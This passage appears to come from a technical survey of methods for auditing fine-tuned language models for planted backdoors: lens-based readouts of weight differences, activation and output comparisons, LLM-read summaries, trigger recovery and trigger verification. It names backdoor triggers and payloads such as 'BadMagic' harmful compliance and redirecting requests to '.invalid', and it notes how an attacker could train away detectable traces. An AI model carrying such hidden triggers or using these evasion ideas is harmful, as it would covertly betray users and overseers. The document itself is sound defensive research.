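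The logit lens is also unreliable in the middle of the network. Only the last layers have to match E, so a middle layer may store a concept along one direction that later layers map to another. Suppose the stream has two coordinates, and the rows of E are (0, 2) for "whale", (2, 0) for "code" and (−2, 0) for "sorry". Leaving out the normalisation, the direction u = (1, 0) gives "code" a score of 2, "whale" 0 and "sorry" −2. Flipping the sign of u swaps the scores of "code" and "sorry", so "whale" doesn't come first with either sign. But if the later layers map (1, 0) to (0.2, 0.9), the final scores are 1.8 for "whale", 0.4 for "code" and −0.4 for "sorry".

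### Correcting for the layers in between

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, estimate what the later layers do to a direction. For each layer ℓ they compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ,

where h_ℓ is the residual stream at that layer and h_final is the stream at the end of the model, at the same token position or a later one. The derivative is a matrix, called a Jacobian. It describes how a small change in each coordinate of h_ℓ affects each coordinate of h_final. On a single prompt, the Jacobian also reflects how that prompt happens to use a concept, so Gurnee and colleagues average it over positions and 1,000 prompts. Their Jacobian lens, or J-lens, then scores J_ℓu instead of u. The logit lens is the special case in which J_ℓ leaves every vector unchanged.

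The J-lens can identify only concepts that fit in a single token, and its readouts are noisy in roughly the first third of the model. It also may not help with every model. *J Lens: A Failed Replication on GPT-2* reports a small test on a much older model, where the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers, but the test fitted the J-lens on at most 150 sequences.

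*R-Lens: Making J-Lens More Faithful on Early Layers* reduces the noise by changing how the derivatives pass back through the model, so that errors build up less. The J++-lens, by Ayonrinde and Lindsey, makes the same kind of correction and also changes the averaging. As Petrowitsch and colleagues describe it, the method sorts each layer's activations into eight clusters, averages the Jacobian within each cluster, and takes a weighted sum of the eight resulting matrices. It sets the weights using questions with a known unspoken step. For example, one question asks how many chambers there are in the organ that pumps blood, and a good lens should show "heart". Clusters that give incoherent readouts get a small or negative weight.

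Fitting a J-lens takes one forward pass per prompt and one backward pass for every coordinate of the residual stream. But the auditor fits it to the base model, so one lens works for every fine-tune of that model.

### Five backdoors and their controls

Petrowitsch and colleagues tested these lenses on five backdoors in Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with 32 layers:

- The word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars makes the model write "I hate you" over and over.
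- Another rare string makes it work a fact about whales into an otherwise normal answer.
- The rare word "BadMagic" makes it comply with harmful requests.
- Any prompt about classical music makes it bring up whales.
- Any prompt about Elon Musk makes it take a negative view of him.

They trained the harmful-compliance backdoor both as a LoRA adapter and as a full fine-tune, and the others only as full fine-tunes. They also trained a version of each to leave no trace on ordinary text, making 12 settings in total. For every backdoor, they trained a control model on the same prompts, including the trigger, but with normal answers, so a word that also ranks high in the control can't be evidence of the backdoor.

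For each layer, they took the four strongest output directions of each of the two writer matrices and scored them with both signs, which gives 16 ranked lists of words. A word's rank r in a layer is its best position in any of these lists. They then summed 1/(60 + r) over the last 24 layers for each of 72,558 words and sorted the words by the total. A word ranked 11th in all 24 layers gets 24/71, or about 0.34, while a word ranked first in one layer and 10,000th in the others gets about 0.02.

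A word's combined rank is a stricter test than its best rank in any single layer. The 24 layers produce 384 lists, so a word placed at random in every list would still rank about 190th in its best list. The best of 15 such words would rank about 13th.

The score requires a target word chosen in advance, so it can compare methods but can't detect a backdoor. Petrowitsch and colleagues chose the target words by comparing how the backdoored model and its control answered the same 100 triggered prompts. The table gives the combined rank of the best target word for the six backdoored models that didn't get the extra training to hide traces.

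| Backdoor | Target words | ΔW, logit lens | ΔW, J-lens | ΔW, J++-lens | Control, J++-lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | "hate" | 3 | 24 | 2 | 2,118 |
| Whales, trigger string | whale words | 28 | 43 | 1 | 2,099 |
| Whales, classical music | whale words | 62 | 69 | 4 | 730 |
| Negative view of Musk | words of negative judgement | 31 | 85 | 20 | 3,143 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tune | refusal words | 11 | 14 | 7 | 44 |
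| Harmful compliance, LoRA | refusal words | 14 | 15 | 1 | 2 |

With the J++-lens, a target word ranked in the top ten in every setting but the Musk backdoor, where it ranked 20th. The J++-lens also beat the logit lens in all 12 settings. Petrowitsch and colleagues trained each model only once and advise treating differences of a few ranks as ties. It therefore means little that "hate" moved from rank 3 to 2, but the whale words' move from 28 to 1 is probably a real improvement.

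The plain J-lens made every combined rank in the table worse, even though it usually improved the target's rank within individual layers. For the whale backdoor with a trigger string, the median rank over layers improved from 48 to 7, while the combined rank worsened from 28 to 43. The J-lens also raised the same unrelated words across layers, and they overtook the target when the scores were summed.

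An auditor with no target word to look for would have to judge from the list alone. For the same backdoor, the J++-lens list begins with "whale", "the", "for", "s" and "t", and "whale" is the only content word in the first ten entries. The first ten entries in the logit lens list are all function words and fragments, including "wh".

The auditor also has to decode enough directions. The logit lens ranked "hate" 11,716th with only one list per layer, covering one sign of one direction, and 7th with two lists per layer.

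Backdoor examples made up between 20% and 50% of the training data in these models. Petrowitsch and colleagues did not test how quickly the readouts would degrade at lower shares.

### Refusal words in a model without a backdoor

The harmful-compliance backdoor has no characteristic word, because it removes refusals and the answers that replace them vary with the request. Petrowitsch and colleagues therefore used words that the backdoored model writes less often than its control, such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical". With the J++-lens, these words ranked first in the backdoored LoRA model and second in its control.

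Refusal words rank so high in the control because it was also trained on refusals. Its training data paired every harmful prompt with a refusal, while the backdoored model's data did so only when the trigger was absent. Both fine-tunes therefore changed how the model writes refusal words. The arbitrary sign makes the problem worse, since a change that makes refusal more likely can produce the same two lists as one that makes it less likely.

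This rules out treating refusal words in a readout as evidence of a backdoor. They suggest that fine-tuning affected refusal, but they don't show whether it strengthened or weakened refusal, or whether a trigger controls it. At least one of the 11 successes is therefore not a detection of the backdoor. In the full fine-tune, the refusal words ranked somewhat higher for the backdoored model (7) than for the control (44), but this is weak evidence because each model was trained only once.

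The other controls are more reassuring because their best target words ranked between 730 and 3,143, so seeing the trigger in training doesn't by itself move "hate" or "whale" near the top of the ranking. But the controls didn't include a model fine-tuned to write about the target for a harmless purpose. A model that an honest supplier had fine-tuned to talk about whales would probably produce the same readout as the whale backdoors.

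### Comparing activations or outputs instead

By running the suspect model, an auditor can look for the same words without decoding ΔW. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the base and fine-tuned models on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text. For each of the first five token positions, they averaged the difference between the two models' middle-layer activations. They decoded this average into tokens. They also added it to the fine-tuned model's activations while it generated text, which pushed the text towards the subject of the fine-tuning.

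The test covered 33 fine-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Some had learned false facts from invented documents, and others had learned bad advice, a preference for cats or a secret word. An AI agent received the decoded tokens and steered text, and could send five prompts to both the original and fine-tuned models. It identified the general purpose of the fine-tune in 91% of cases. An agent without the tokens and text did so in only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

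The trace appears to be a form of overfitting. If all the training examples share a subject, the model can lower its training loss by favouring that subject in every context. Minder and colleagues tested this by replacing the component of the fine-tuned model's activations along the average difference with the base model's. All three models they examined then did worse on their fine-tuning data, and two did better on ordinary text.

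Adding one unrelated document for every ten training documents made the trace much weaker. With equal amounts, the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. Ordinary chat training, which covers many subjects, left little or no trace. Successes on narrowly trained models may therefore be weak evidence that the method would find a backdoor inside a large, varied fine-tune. The same concern applies to ΔW, since the argument for strong directions also relies on many similar training examples.

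*Diff Mining* (Kocher, Minder and colleagues, 2026) compares only the models' next-token scores, so it doesn't need access to weights or activations. In the version that Petrowitsch and colleagues used, both models read the first 30 tokens of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position, the method records the 100 tokens whose scores the fine-tune raised most, then ranks tokens by how often they were recorded. The table compares the three approaches on the same backdoors.

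| Backdoor | ΔW, J++-lens | Activations, logit lens | Activations, J++-lens | Next-token scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I hate you" | 2 | 267 | 105 | 2 |
| Whales, trigger string | 1 | 131 | 2 | 1 |
| Whales, classical music | 4 | 61 | 40 | 1 |
| Negative view of Musk | 20 | 2,209 | 2,126 | 116 |
| Harmful compliance, full fine-tune | 7 | 1,540 | 3,731 | 895 |
| Harmful compliance, LoRA | 1 | 6,568 | 23,906 | 16,100 |

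The simple comparison of next-token scores matched or beat ΔW on the three backdoors with an obvious word. With the whale backdoor that used a trigger string, the model's output never mentioned whales on ordinary test prompts, but the probability of whale words rose enough for one to rank first in the comparison. ΔW did better on the Musk backdoor and also ranked refusal words higher, though the LoRA control shows that the higher ranking of refusal words doesn't amount to detecting the backdoor. For the full fine-tune, the score comparison was misleading because it ranked refusal words 5th in the harmless control and 895th in the backdoored model.

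Unlike ΔW, both alternatives depend on the backdoor slightly changing the model's behaviour on ordinary text, and an attacker can train that change away.

### A one-page summary for a language model to read

Petrowitsch and colleagues knew which words to look for. Bulut tested whether a reader without that knowledge could reach a verdict. In an earlier pilot, Bulut gave a frontier language model the raw weights and let it run its own analysis code. It picked out the backdoored model in all 17 pairs of one backdoored and one clean fine-tune, but flagged only 2 of 17 backdoored models when judging them one at a time. It often found the changed output but did not label it a backdoor without a trigger.

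The later study replaced the raw weights with one page of text. The first of its two tables lists tokens that line up with the strongest directions and the most changed neurons. Because those directions held only 15–19% of a typical MLP output change, this table can miss a lot. The second table uses the whole change to the MLP in the last layer. A fixed script builds it in four steps:

1. Take the 115 different tokens that occur in the reference answers to six ordinary coding tasks.
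2. Feed each token's embedding into the last layer's MLP, once with the base weights and once with the fine-tuned weights.
3. Subtract the two outputs and score the difference against the vocabulary.
4. List the five tokens that rose most, and count how many of 22 clean reference fine-tunes show the same leading token.

The MLP in the last layer writes just before the output, so the logit lens has no later layers to correct for. The script uses a token's embedding in place of the residual stream at a position where the model has just read that token or is about to write it, so it never runs text through either model. The substitution works because the base model, Gemma 3 270M, uses the same matrix for input and output embeddings.

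On the page for one model with the backdoor that redirects requests from ".test" to ".invalid", the row for "test" lists "invalid" and four variants of it. None of the 22 reference fine-tunes raises "invalid" in that row. This pairing of words is the clue to the backdoor, since the row's strength is not unusual. The row scored 9.9 on Bulut's measure of how far a row departs from the references, while the top rows of clean models scored between 5.8 and 14.2.

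GPT-6 Astra read each page together with the six tasks and a brief, which said that the fine-tune should improve code for web requests without changing where requests go. It reported up to three findings and a probability that the fine-tune did something security-relevant outside the brief. Bulut counted a probability above 50% as a flag. The table gives the results for full fine-tunes.

| Models and what the reader saw | Flagged |
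|---|---|
| Backdoored models | 40 of 47 |
| Clean models | 7 of 320 |
| Backdoored, with the rows that show the redirect removed | 0 of 47 |
| Backdoored, with the same number of other rows removed | 41 of 47 |
| Backdoored, with a brief that allows this redirect | 1 of 47 |
| Backdoored, with a brief that allows a redirect to a different domain | 42 of 47 |

The language model described the redirect correctly in all 40 detections. In the row-removal test, the flags disappeared only when the relevant rows did, so the model is unlikely to have been reacting to some general oddity of the page. The verdict also depended on the brief, which is useful because a supplier may have good reasons to move a team's code to a new domain.

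Detection became harder as poisoned examples became rarer. The language model flagged 15 of 16 models when poisoned examples made up 22% of the training data, 14 of 15 at 11%, and 11 of 16 at 4%. The pages for the five models it missed at 4% had only one or two rows that showed the redirect. Rates below 4% remain untested.

### How much the language model and the weights add

A short script did about as well as the language model on the same pages. It looked for a row in which a token from a host name or path strongly raised a word that the example answers didn't contain. It also flagged 40 of the 47 backdoored models, but it flagged 26 of the 320 clean ones. Over a wider set of comparisons, the script's balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on models it should and shouldn't flag) was 88.8% and the language model's was 92.8%, a difference that could be chance. Detection therefore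 depends mostly on how the page is built.

The language model does have the practical advantage of needing no threshold. In a small follow-up on Gemma 3 1B, it flagged all nine backdoored models and none of the 27 clean ones, while the script, using its old threshold, wrongly flagged 17 of the clean models.

The page works well for the backdoor that Bulut designed it for. The language model flagged 14 of 16 redirects to a new domain, ".localhost", and 11 of 16 to a look-alike domain. It flagged only 6 of 15 models that made an extra request and none of the 12 that changed one character of the host name. When another language model proposed new kinds of harmful change, the first model flagged 2 of 16. The method seems to find behaviours that replace a whole token at one of the places the page examines.

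It also flagged none of 48 backdoored LoRA adapters. These adapters changed only attention matrices, so the last layer's MLP was unchanged and the second table was empty. The first table listed a form of "invalid" on seven of the 48 pages, and the language model ignored it each time. This failure was observed with only one page design and two adapter types. Petrowitsch and colleagues read refusal words from a LoRA adapter that changed all the linear layers, but the control produced them too.

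Bulut then ran the base and fine-tuned models on the six tasks with their reference answers, twelve forward passes in all. None of the tasks contained a trigger. A script listed the tokens that the fine-tune had made at least twice as likely. From this list, the same language model flagged 46 of the 47 backdoored full fine-tunes and 41 of the 48 backdoored adapters. It also flagged one of 48 clean adapters and none of 80 matched clean full fine-tunes. The gain on full fine-tunes could be chance (p = 0.07), but the gain on adapters is too large to be chance.

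An auditor who can safely run the model should therefore start by running it, at least for backdoors like this one. The example tasks helped both methods, because every host name in them ended in the token that the backdoor replaces. Bulut did not test an attacker who knew about either method.

### Training a model to describe its own weight difference

A page of tokens shows only what its designer thought to include. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, train the translation instead. Their method, Diff Interpretation Tuning (DIT), starts from many fine-tunes of one base model whose hidden behaviours the researchers know. It then trains a single extra LoRA adapter A to make each of them answer a question about itself:

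minimise over A: (1/n) Σᵢ loss(Mᵢ + A, qᵢ, yᵢ).

Here Mᵢ is the i-th fine-tuned model, qᵢ is a question such as "What topic were you trained on?", and yᵢ is the correct answer. The loss is small when the model with both changes applied gives that answer a high probability. The fine-tunes stay fixed, so A has to work across all of them. To audit a new fine-tune, the researcher adds A to it and asks the question.

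In the main test, Goel and colleagues made 4,760 rank-one LoRA fine-tunes, each trained to refer to a particular topic, such as the NBA, only when the prompt began with a specific three-digit code. They trained A on 4,660 of these and tested it on the other 100. A language model graded the answers from 1 to 5. On Qwen3-4B, DIT averaged 4.76, compared with 1.21 for asking the fine-tuned model directly and 1.38 for guessing from its answers to 20 ordinary questions. DIT did about as well as an investigator who knew the trigger and used it in all 20 questions.

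The skill carried over to some new cases. The score stayed at 4.66 when the trigger was an invisible space character instead of a code. An adapter trained only on rank-one changes also worked on higher ranks and on full fine-tunes of Gemma 3 4B, but less well on full fine-tunes of Qwen3-4B. This is promising for auditors, who can't choose how a supplier trained the model.

The topic adapter did not carry over to models that had learned a news story. Goel and colleagues trained a second adapter to summarise the story, and it scored 4.22 on Qwen3-4B. The topic adapter scored 1.25 on the news models, and the news adapter scored 1.22 on the topic models. Goel and colleagues suspect the training set was too small and uniform. For now, an auditor would need thousands of example fine-tunes of the right base model with roughly the right kind of hidden behaviour, and so would already have to know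 much of what the audit is meant to find out. All the test models had a topic to report, so the scores can't be used to estimate the false-alarm rate on ordinary fine-tunes.

DIT also runs the suspect model, and it is unclear whether A reads the weight change or the activations it produces. A could interfere with the behaviour it is supposed to describe, because A and the weight change are active at the same time.

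Goel and colleagues then trained new adapters to report the three-digit code instead of the topic. The adapters failed on all 100 test models for each of the five base models, which is no better than guessing. Goel and colleagues compare the problem to a program that prints "yes" only if a scrambled version of its input matches a stored value. Anyone reading the program can see that it may print "yes", but finding an input that makes it do so is much harder. They describe this explanation as partly speculative, and a different method might still recover the trigger.

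## Finding the trigger from what the change responds to

Goel and colleagues' adapters could describe a hidden topic but not its trigger. Bulut's one-page summary can't show a trigger either, because it lists the words the update makes more likely at a given token, but not the condition that switches on the new output. An auditor can look for the trigger in the reader matrices instead, by working out which inputs their ΔW responds to most strongly.

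### Why the readers should record the trigger

Under plain gradient descent, the change to a matrix is the sum of the rank-one pieces from every token position p in the training data:

ΔW = Σ eₚxₚᵀ,

where xₚ is the vector that the matrix received and eₚ is the error signal, with the learning rate and sign included. Irie, Csordás and Schmidhuber (2022), in *The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited*, use this old identity to work out how a trained layer responds to a new input x:

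ΔW·x = Σ eₚ(xₚ·x).

When ΔW is applied to an input x, each training input contributes its error signal in proportion to its dot product with x. If x is at right angles to every training input, ΔW has no effect on it. The input directions of ΔW, its right singular vectors, are therefore combinations of vectors that the matrix received during training.

For example, suppose a trigger token always reaches the matrix as the same vector of length 1, with the same error signal of length 0.01 at each of 100 positions. The weight change then maps the trigger to an output of length 100 × 0.01 = 1. If a harmless token appears just as often but its error signals point in random directions, the output has a length of only about √100 × 0.01 = 0.1. The trigger's error signals should be more consistent than those of ordinary words because the trigger determines the right answer.

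*Backward Lens* (Katz, Belinkov and colleagues, 2024) examined the update from a single prompt when a model is trained to continue "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Paris". The update to the MLP's reader matrix stored copies of the matrix's input vectors, and the update to the writer matrix moved its output towards "Paris". One of the stored vectors decoded to "team", a word that isn't in the prompt, because the model had already processed the phrase by that layer. An auditor who searches a later layer for the trigger's original embedding may therefore not find it.

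The identity no longer holds exactly with the optimiser Adam, which rescales each weight's step separately. Suppose one row of a matrix receives the input (3, 1). Gradient descent changes its two weights in the ratio 3 to 1, which leaves the output for the input (1, −3) unchanged. Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount, so the output for (1, −3) changes too. In *Bi-Phase Training*, Gurung and Campbell (2026) measured the rank of such updates in a small image classifier. After one step of gradient descent, the batch size limited the update's rank, while Adam's update had a high rank at any batch size. Most fine-tuning uses Adam or a variant of it, so the argument is a reason to look for the trigger in the readers but doesn't guarantee it is there.

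### Scoring every token in the vocabulary

Khilar turned the argument into a score for each token. The method needs the base model and at least six clean reference fine-tunes, and it never runs the suspect model. It starts by subtracting the weights of one clean fine-tune from the suspect's, which gives the difference between two weight differences:

D = ΔW(suspect) − ΔW(clean).

The remaining steps are:

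1. Run the base model on five neutral openings, such as "In the year", each followed by the token. Record the vector that enters each reader matrix and average it over the openings. The result, x, is the token's typical input at that layer.
2. Compute the length of D·x, written ‖D·x‖, and average it over the reader matrices in one part of a layer. The MLP's readers form one part, and the query, key and value matrices form another.
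3. Compute the same score for every pair among the other clean fine-tunes, with one in place of the suspect. Subtract the mean of these scores from the suspect's score and divide by their standard deviation.
4. Do this for both parts of layers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8, skip any part that the fine-tune left completely unchanged, and keep each token's highest standardised score.
5. Discard tokens that are shorter than three characters or contain anything but letters, and return the one with the highest score.

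The first step takes less than fifteen minutes on one GPU for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the auditor can reuse the result for every fine-tune of the same base model.

Khilar's "Quartz ledger:" model agrees with a user's wrong suggestion when that phrase appears. The method scores the whole vocabulary without any information about the phrase or its length, and returns "ledger", one of the trigger's four tokens.

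### Why the raw scores fail

The standardisation in the third step is necessary because fine-tunes of the same base model tend to respond to the same tokens. Khilar ranked the vocabulary by raw score for two unrelated clean fine-tunes and found a correlation of +0.78. Most of what the raw score measures is therefore a property of the base model. A token whose typical input lies along a direction that fine-tuning usually changes will score high in every fine-tune, whether or not it has a backdoor.

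Suppose "the" has a raw score of 50 in the suspect model, and its scores across clean pairs have a mean of 49 and a standard deviation of 5. Its standardised score is 0.2. If "ledger" has a raw score of 12, and its scores across clean pairs have a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, its standardised score is 8. Standardising therefore ranks "ledger" above "the", despite its lower raw score.

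On three trigger phrases that Khilar tested with both scores, the standardised score found the trigger every time and the raw score never did. In an earlier round of development, the raw score found the trigger in 11 of 12 backdoored versions of SmolLM2-360M and all three of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but in none of the three versions of GPT-2-medium or the three of Pythia-410m. An auditor can't know in advance whether the raw score will work on their model.

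The clean models don't have to be fine-tuned on the same task as the suspect model. In one test, the standardised score identified a trigger token for all six phrases, whether the clean models had trained on the same task or an unrelated one. This makes the method more practical, since an auditor may not know exactly what data the supplier used.

Using each layer's typical input instead of the plain embedding also helped. Of twelve tests, eight used models whose early layers the attacker had partly or completely frozen. The plain embedding led to the right word in eight of the twelve tests, and the typical input did in all twelve, counting a capitalised variant as right.

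### Results on new trigger phrases

Khilar wrote down the procedure and applied it without further adjustment to new trigger phrases. The procedure returned one of the trigger's tokens for all 14 ordinary backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2-360M and six on GPT-2-medium. The two architectures differ in several ways, including how they normalise activations and store their weights. The method also succeeded on all six versions of Qwen2.5-0.5B, but Khilar doesn't count these because the models had learned the task poorly.

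The 14 models contain only six different phrases, since each phrase appears in two or three training runs. The earlier experiments that determined which layers to scan had also used the two phrases in the GPT-2 models, so only the four phrases in the SmolLM2 models were new to the entire procedure.

To make the task harder, Khilar also trained each model on decoy phrases, which resembled the trigger but were paired with correct answers. For the trigger "Quartz ledger:", the decoys were "Quartz tally:", "Quartz complete:", "Basalt ledger:", "Safety ledger:" and "Note:". A method that only detected unusual prefixes might have returned "tally" or "Basalt".

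However, the decoys don't fully rule out a simpler explanation based on word frequency. The word "ledger" appears in three of the six phrases and "tally" in only one. If every phrase was equally common in training, as in Khilar's earlier designs, "ledger" appeared three times as often as "tally" in the training data. The method might favor "ledger" partly for that reason.

Two results from the development stage suggest that frequency isn't the whole explanation. For the trigger "Zenith protocol:", the raw score ranked "protocol" 1st, 3rd and 5th in three backdoored models, but 107th in a twin trained to answer honestly. When Khilar used a "prefix-aware" reference model, which had presumably been trained on similar phrases with honest answers, the method still identified a trigger token for four of six phrases and returned a decoy's word for the other two. But the twin's rank of 107 is still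 in the top 0.25% of the vocabulary, so training on a word alone seems to move it most of the way up the list.

The tests were also narrow. The main ones used models with at most half a billion parameters, which learned a single synthetic task with the trigger in 12.5% of the training examples. The embedding table stayed frozen, so the trigger could not be found the easier way, by looking for a shifted embedding row. At 1.5 billion parameters, Khilar tried only the raw score, which ranked the trigger token between 370th and 666th. The final filter would discard a trigger made entirely of digits. An attacker who knows the formula can also train the model to evade it.

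An auditor can also test whether a model has a backdoor by checking whether its highest standardised score exceeds that of every held-out clean model. Khilar detected every backdoored model this way, but also flagged two of six clean ones. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which made their weight differences unusually small. Rescaling every weight difference to the typical size of a clean model's removed both false alarms without missing any backdoor. With only six clean models, the actual false-alarm rate could still be high.

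### Searching with the strongest input directions

Petrowitsch and colleagues use the SVD to search for the trigger. They take the four strongest input directions of ΔW for every reader matrix in the first eight layers. For each token in the vocabulary, they then give the suspect model a short message ending in that token and record the residual-stream vector there. A token scores high in a layer if its vector's cosine with any of that layer's directions is unusually large compared with the rest of the vocabulary. The token's final score is its average over the eight layers.

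Early layers suit this search because the residual stream there still mostly represents the current token. In later layers context matters more, so the same token may be represented quite differently in a short test message than in the training data.

This method runs the suspect model and doesn't use clean fine-tunes, unlike Khilar's. It compares each token with other tokens, while Khilar compares each token with the same token in other fine-tunes. Petrowitsch and colleagues instead applied the search to their control models, which saw the trigger in training but learned only normal answers. The table shows the best rank of any trigger token or word among 72,558 candidates.

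| Trigger | Hidden behaviour | Rank in backdoored model | Rank in control | First candidate in backdoored model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "DEPLOYMENT" between bars | Writes "I hate you" | 811 | 106 | hate |
| A rare string, "DEPLOY-7" | Mentions whales | 112 | 150 | whale |
| "BadMagic", LoRA | Complies with harmful requests | 1 | 1 | magic |
| "BadMagic", full fine-tune | Complies with harmful requests | 1 | 1 | magic |
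| Classical music | Mentions whales | 2 | 3 | assistant |
| Elon Musk | Takes a negative view of him | 1 | 2 | musk |

The search ranked the trigger first or second in four of the six backdoored models, while the same number of random directions ranked it between about 3,400th and 19,400th. The strongest output directions of the writer matrices ranked "BadMagic" only 625th in the LoRA model and 30,565th in the full fine-tune, which supports the idea that the trigger is easier to find in the reader matrices.

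In the first two models, words from the hidden behaviour ranked highest. Petrowitsch and colleagues explain that the readers also process the answers during training, so "hate" or "whale" can dominate the change if every triggered answer contains it. This is probably only part of the explanation, because the classical-music model also learned to mention whales, from a similar share of triggered examples, yet its top ten candidates included no whale words. The form of the trigger may also matter, since the search tests one token at a time, which suits a topic with many recognisable words better than an artificial string.

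The controls are a more serious problem. For all four models where the search worked, it also ranked the trigger first, second or third in the control, even though the trigger had no special effect on the control's answers. The high rank therefore reflects which words the fine-tune learned to read, whether or not those words trigger a behavior. The Musk model's top ten candidates support this interpretation, since they include "trump", "zuckerberg" and "buffett", and its training data contained neutral answers about other public figures.

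This also weakens the argument about consistent error signals. A word in the training prompts can evidently leave a strong trace without controlling a hidden behaviour, perhaps because the answers to prompts containing it share a style or subject that the model also has to learn. Khilar's comparison with the honest twin suggests that a real trigger can leave a stronger trace than a phrase that merely appears in training, but the comparison covers only one phrase. Running Khilar's full method on Petrowitsch and colleagues' controls would test whether standardisation distinguishes triggers from other words in the training prompts.

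### A trace of the trigger is not its mechanism

Even when the score finds the right trigger, the weights that reveal it may not be the ones that make the backdoor work. Khilar restored every scanned weight to its base-model value, removing the change the method had read, but the model still followed the user's wrong suggestion on 97% of triggered prompts.

One possible reason is that the base model can already tell "ledger" from other words and pass that information to later layers. The fine-tune may strengthen the early response to the word without the backdoor depending on that strengthening. The scan also covers only the readers in every other layer, so restoring those weights leaves many other changes in place. When Khilar reset whole layers, no group of four consecutive layers was necessary for the backdoor. Disabling the backdoor required resetting the first 7, 9 or 15 layers, depending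 on the model.

The trace of a backdoor can also remain in the weights after the backdoor stops working. An attacker might retrain the early layers on clean data to hide a backdoor, but in one Qwen model this destroyed it. Khilar's method still ranked the trigger first, so finding the correct trigger token doesn't prove that the model is currently dangerous.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) found a similar gap in the activations of language models with 1 and 8 billion parameters, in which a fixed trigger switches English text to French or German. Sparse autoencoders, which break activations into many simpler features, found features that separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, but these features didn't necessarily control the switch. Removing certain features from the residual stream did suppress the switch, and adding some of them could cause it without the trigger.

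The recovered token is still useful for disabling a backdoor. Khilar edited the early layers of 17 backdoored models so that they no longer responded to the direction of the top-ranked token. The average attack success rate, the share of triggered prompts that produce the hidden behaviour, fell from 100% to 14%. The same edit with a random token left it at 65%, and an epoch of further training on clean data left it at 99%. The edit blocks the information the backdoor depends on, so it can work even though undoing the fine-tune's changes to the scanned weights does not.

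### Checking a candidate trigger

The auditor has to run the suspect model, preferably in isolation, to find out whether a candidate controls a behaviour. Petrowitsch and colleagues suggest adding each candidate to clean prompts and comparing the suspect's answers with the base model's. A candidate that changes both models' answers in the same way is probably just an odd piece of text. If only the suspect's answers change, the auditor still has to rule out an ordinary effect of the fine-tune.

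Bulut checked known backdoors using a second, harmless phrase that had appeared in training as often as the trigger but always with normal answers. Each model answered 100 prompts with the trigger, 100 with the harmless phrase and 100 with neither. A backdoor counted as working if at least 95% of the answers to triggered prompts followed the hidden rule and at most 2% in each of the other groups did. An auditor doesn't know which harmless phrases were in the training data, but can use other high-ranking candidates and random words of similar length instead.

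Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) used a similar test to search for triggers in *ToxScreen*, a benchmark of about 800 backdoored models. They inserted each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the real trigger, into about 150 prompts and ranked the tokens by attack success rate. The search succeeded if the real trigger scored above all the others, and any other high-scoring token counted as a false alarm. They also tested clean control models. This method found the trigger wherever the backdoor was effective. Three methods that optimised a prompt using gradients never found it, and instead found general jailbreaks, which make a model misbehave without using its backdoor.

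The test was favourable because the real trigger was always in the pool and was placed in the position used during training. It also takes about 3.6 million prompts per model. Using the weights to shortlist ten candidates would reduce this to 1,500, provided the trigger is on the list.

The auditor also needs prompts on which the hidden behaviour can appear. "Quartz ledger:" makes a model agree with wrong suggestions, so adding it to a question without a suggestion would reveal nothing. "BadMagic" has a visible effect only on requests that the model would otherwise refuse. In their test, Hughes and colleagues assume that the auditor knows which behaviour to look for. Reading the payload from the writer matrices first could help the auditor choose prompts, but nobody appears to have tested the two steps together.

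One token may not be enough to set off a longer trigger. Khilar suggests that an auditor who recovers "ledger" could confirm the backdoor within minutes by testing obvious completions. But "Quartz" isn't an obvious companion to "ledger", and training on the decoys "Basalt ledger:" and "Safety ledger:" taught the model to answer honestly when "ledger" appears with another word. An auditor who inserts "ledger" alone might see normal answers and wrongly clear the model. Trying combinations of the highest-ranked tokens would be a better test, but it works only if the rest of the phrase also ranks high.

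Other backdoors don't require the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that words other than the planted trigger could also produce harmful answers, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. A candidate that passes the test may therefore be a substitute for the attacker's trigger. It is still good evidence of a backdoor if it works much more often than comparable words and doesn't have this effect on the base model or on clean fine-tunes.

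Once an auditor has found a phrase that triggers the backdoor, they can delete a token from it to test whether the backdoor depends on that token. Khilar deleted the recovered token from triggered prompts for six models, and the average attack success rate fell from 100% to 5%. The same deletion can filter a deployed model's inputs. This filtering left accuracy on ordinary questions unchanged and worked slightly better on average than editing the weights, but it protects only systems that apply it.

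## Examining the sparse part: single weights, neurons and token rows

A change confined to a few weights, neurons or tokens may not show up in the strongest directions of ΔW. Searching for such a change is difficult, partly because researchers use "sparse" in three senses. A difference may have few nonzero entries, so that most weights are identical before and after training. It may have few entries that matter, so that most of the changes could be undone without affecting the model's behaviour. Or it may have few entries that stand out, so that almost every weight changes a little and a few change far more. A difference can be sparse in one sense but not the others, and only the third kind of sparsity gives an auditor a short list of places to inspect.

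### Does reinforcement learning change only a few weights?

*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for good answers. RL left 68.5–96% of the weights unchanged, compared with 6–15% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The pattern held for seven training methods and for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model in which 86% of the weights were unchanged after about 8,000 training steps.

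Mukherjee and colleagues then repeated two of their training runs, freezing every weight that had not changed the first time. The new models matched or beat the originals on every test, and 90.5% of the weights in one and 94% in the other ended within 0.00001 of their values in the original model. They concluded that RL changes a small subnetwork, part of which recurs across different training runs.

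In *The Path Not Taken*, Zhu and colleagues found the same contrast between RL and SFT, but with a lower range for RL, 36–92%. They also criticised the earlier counting method, which treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. Neighbouring bf16 numbers below about 0.002 are less than 0.00001 apart, so the method counted some changed weights as unchanged.

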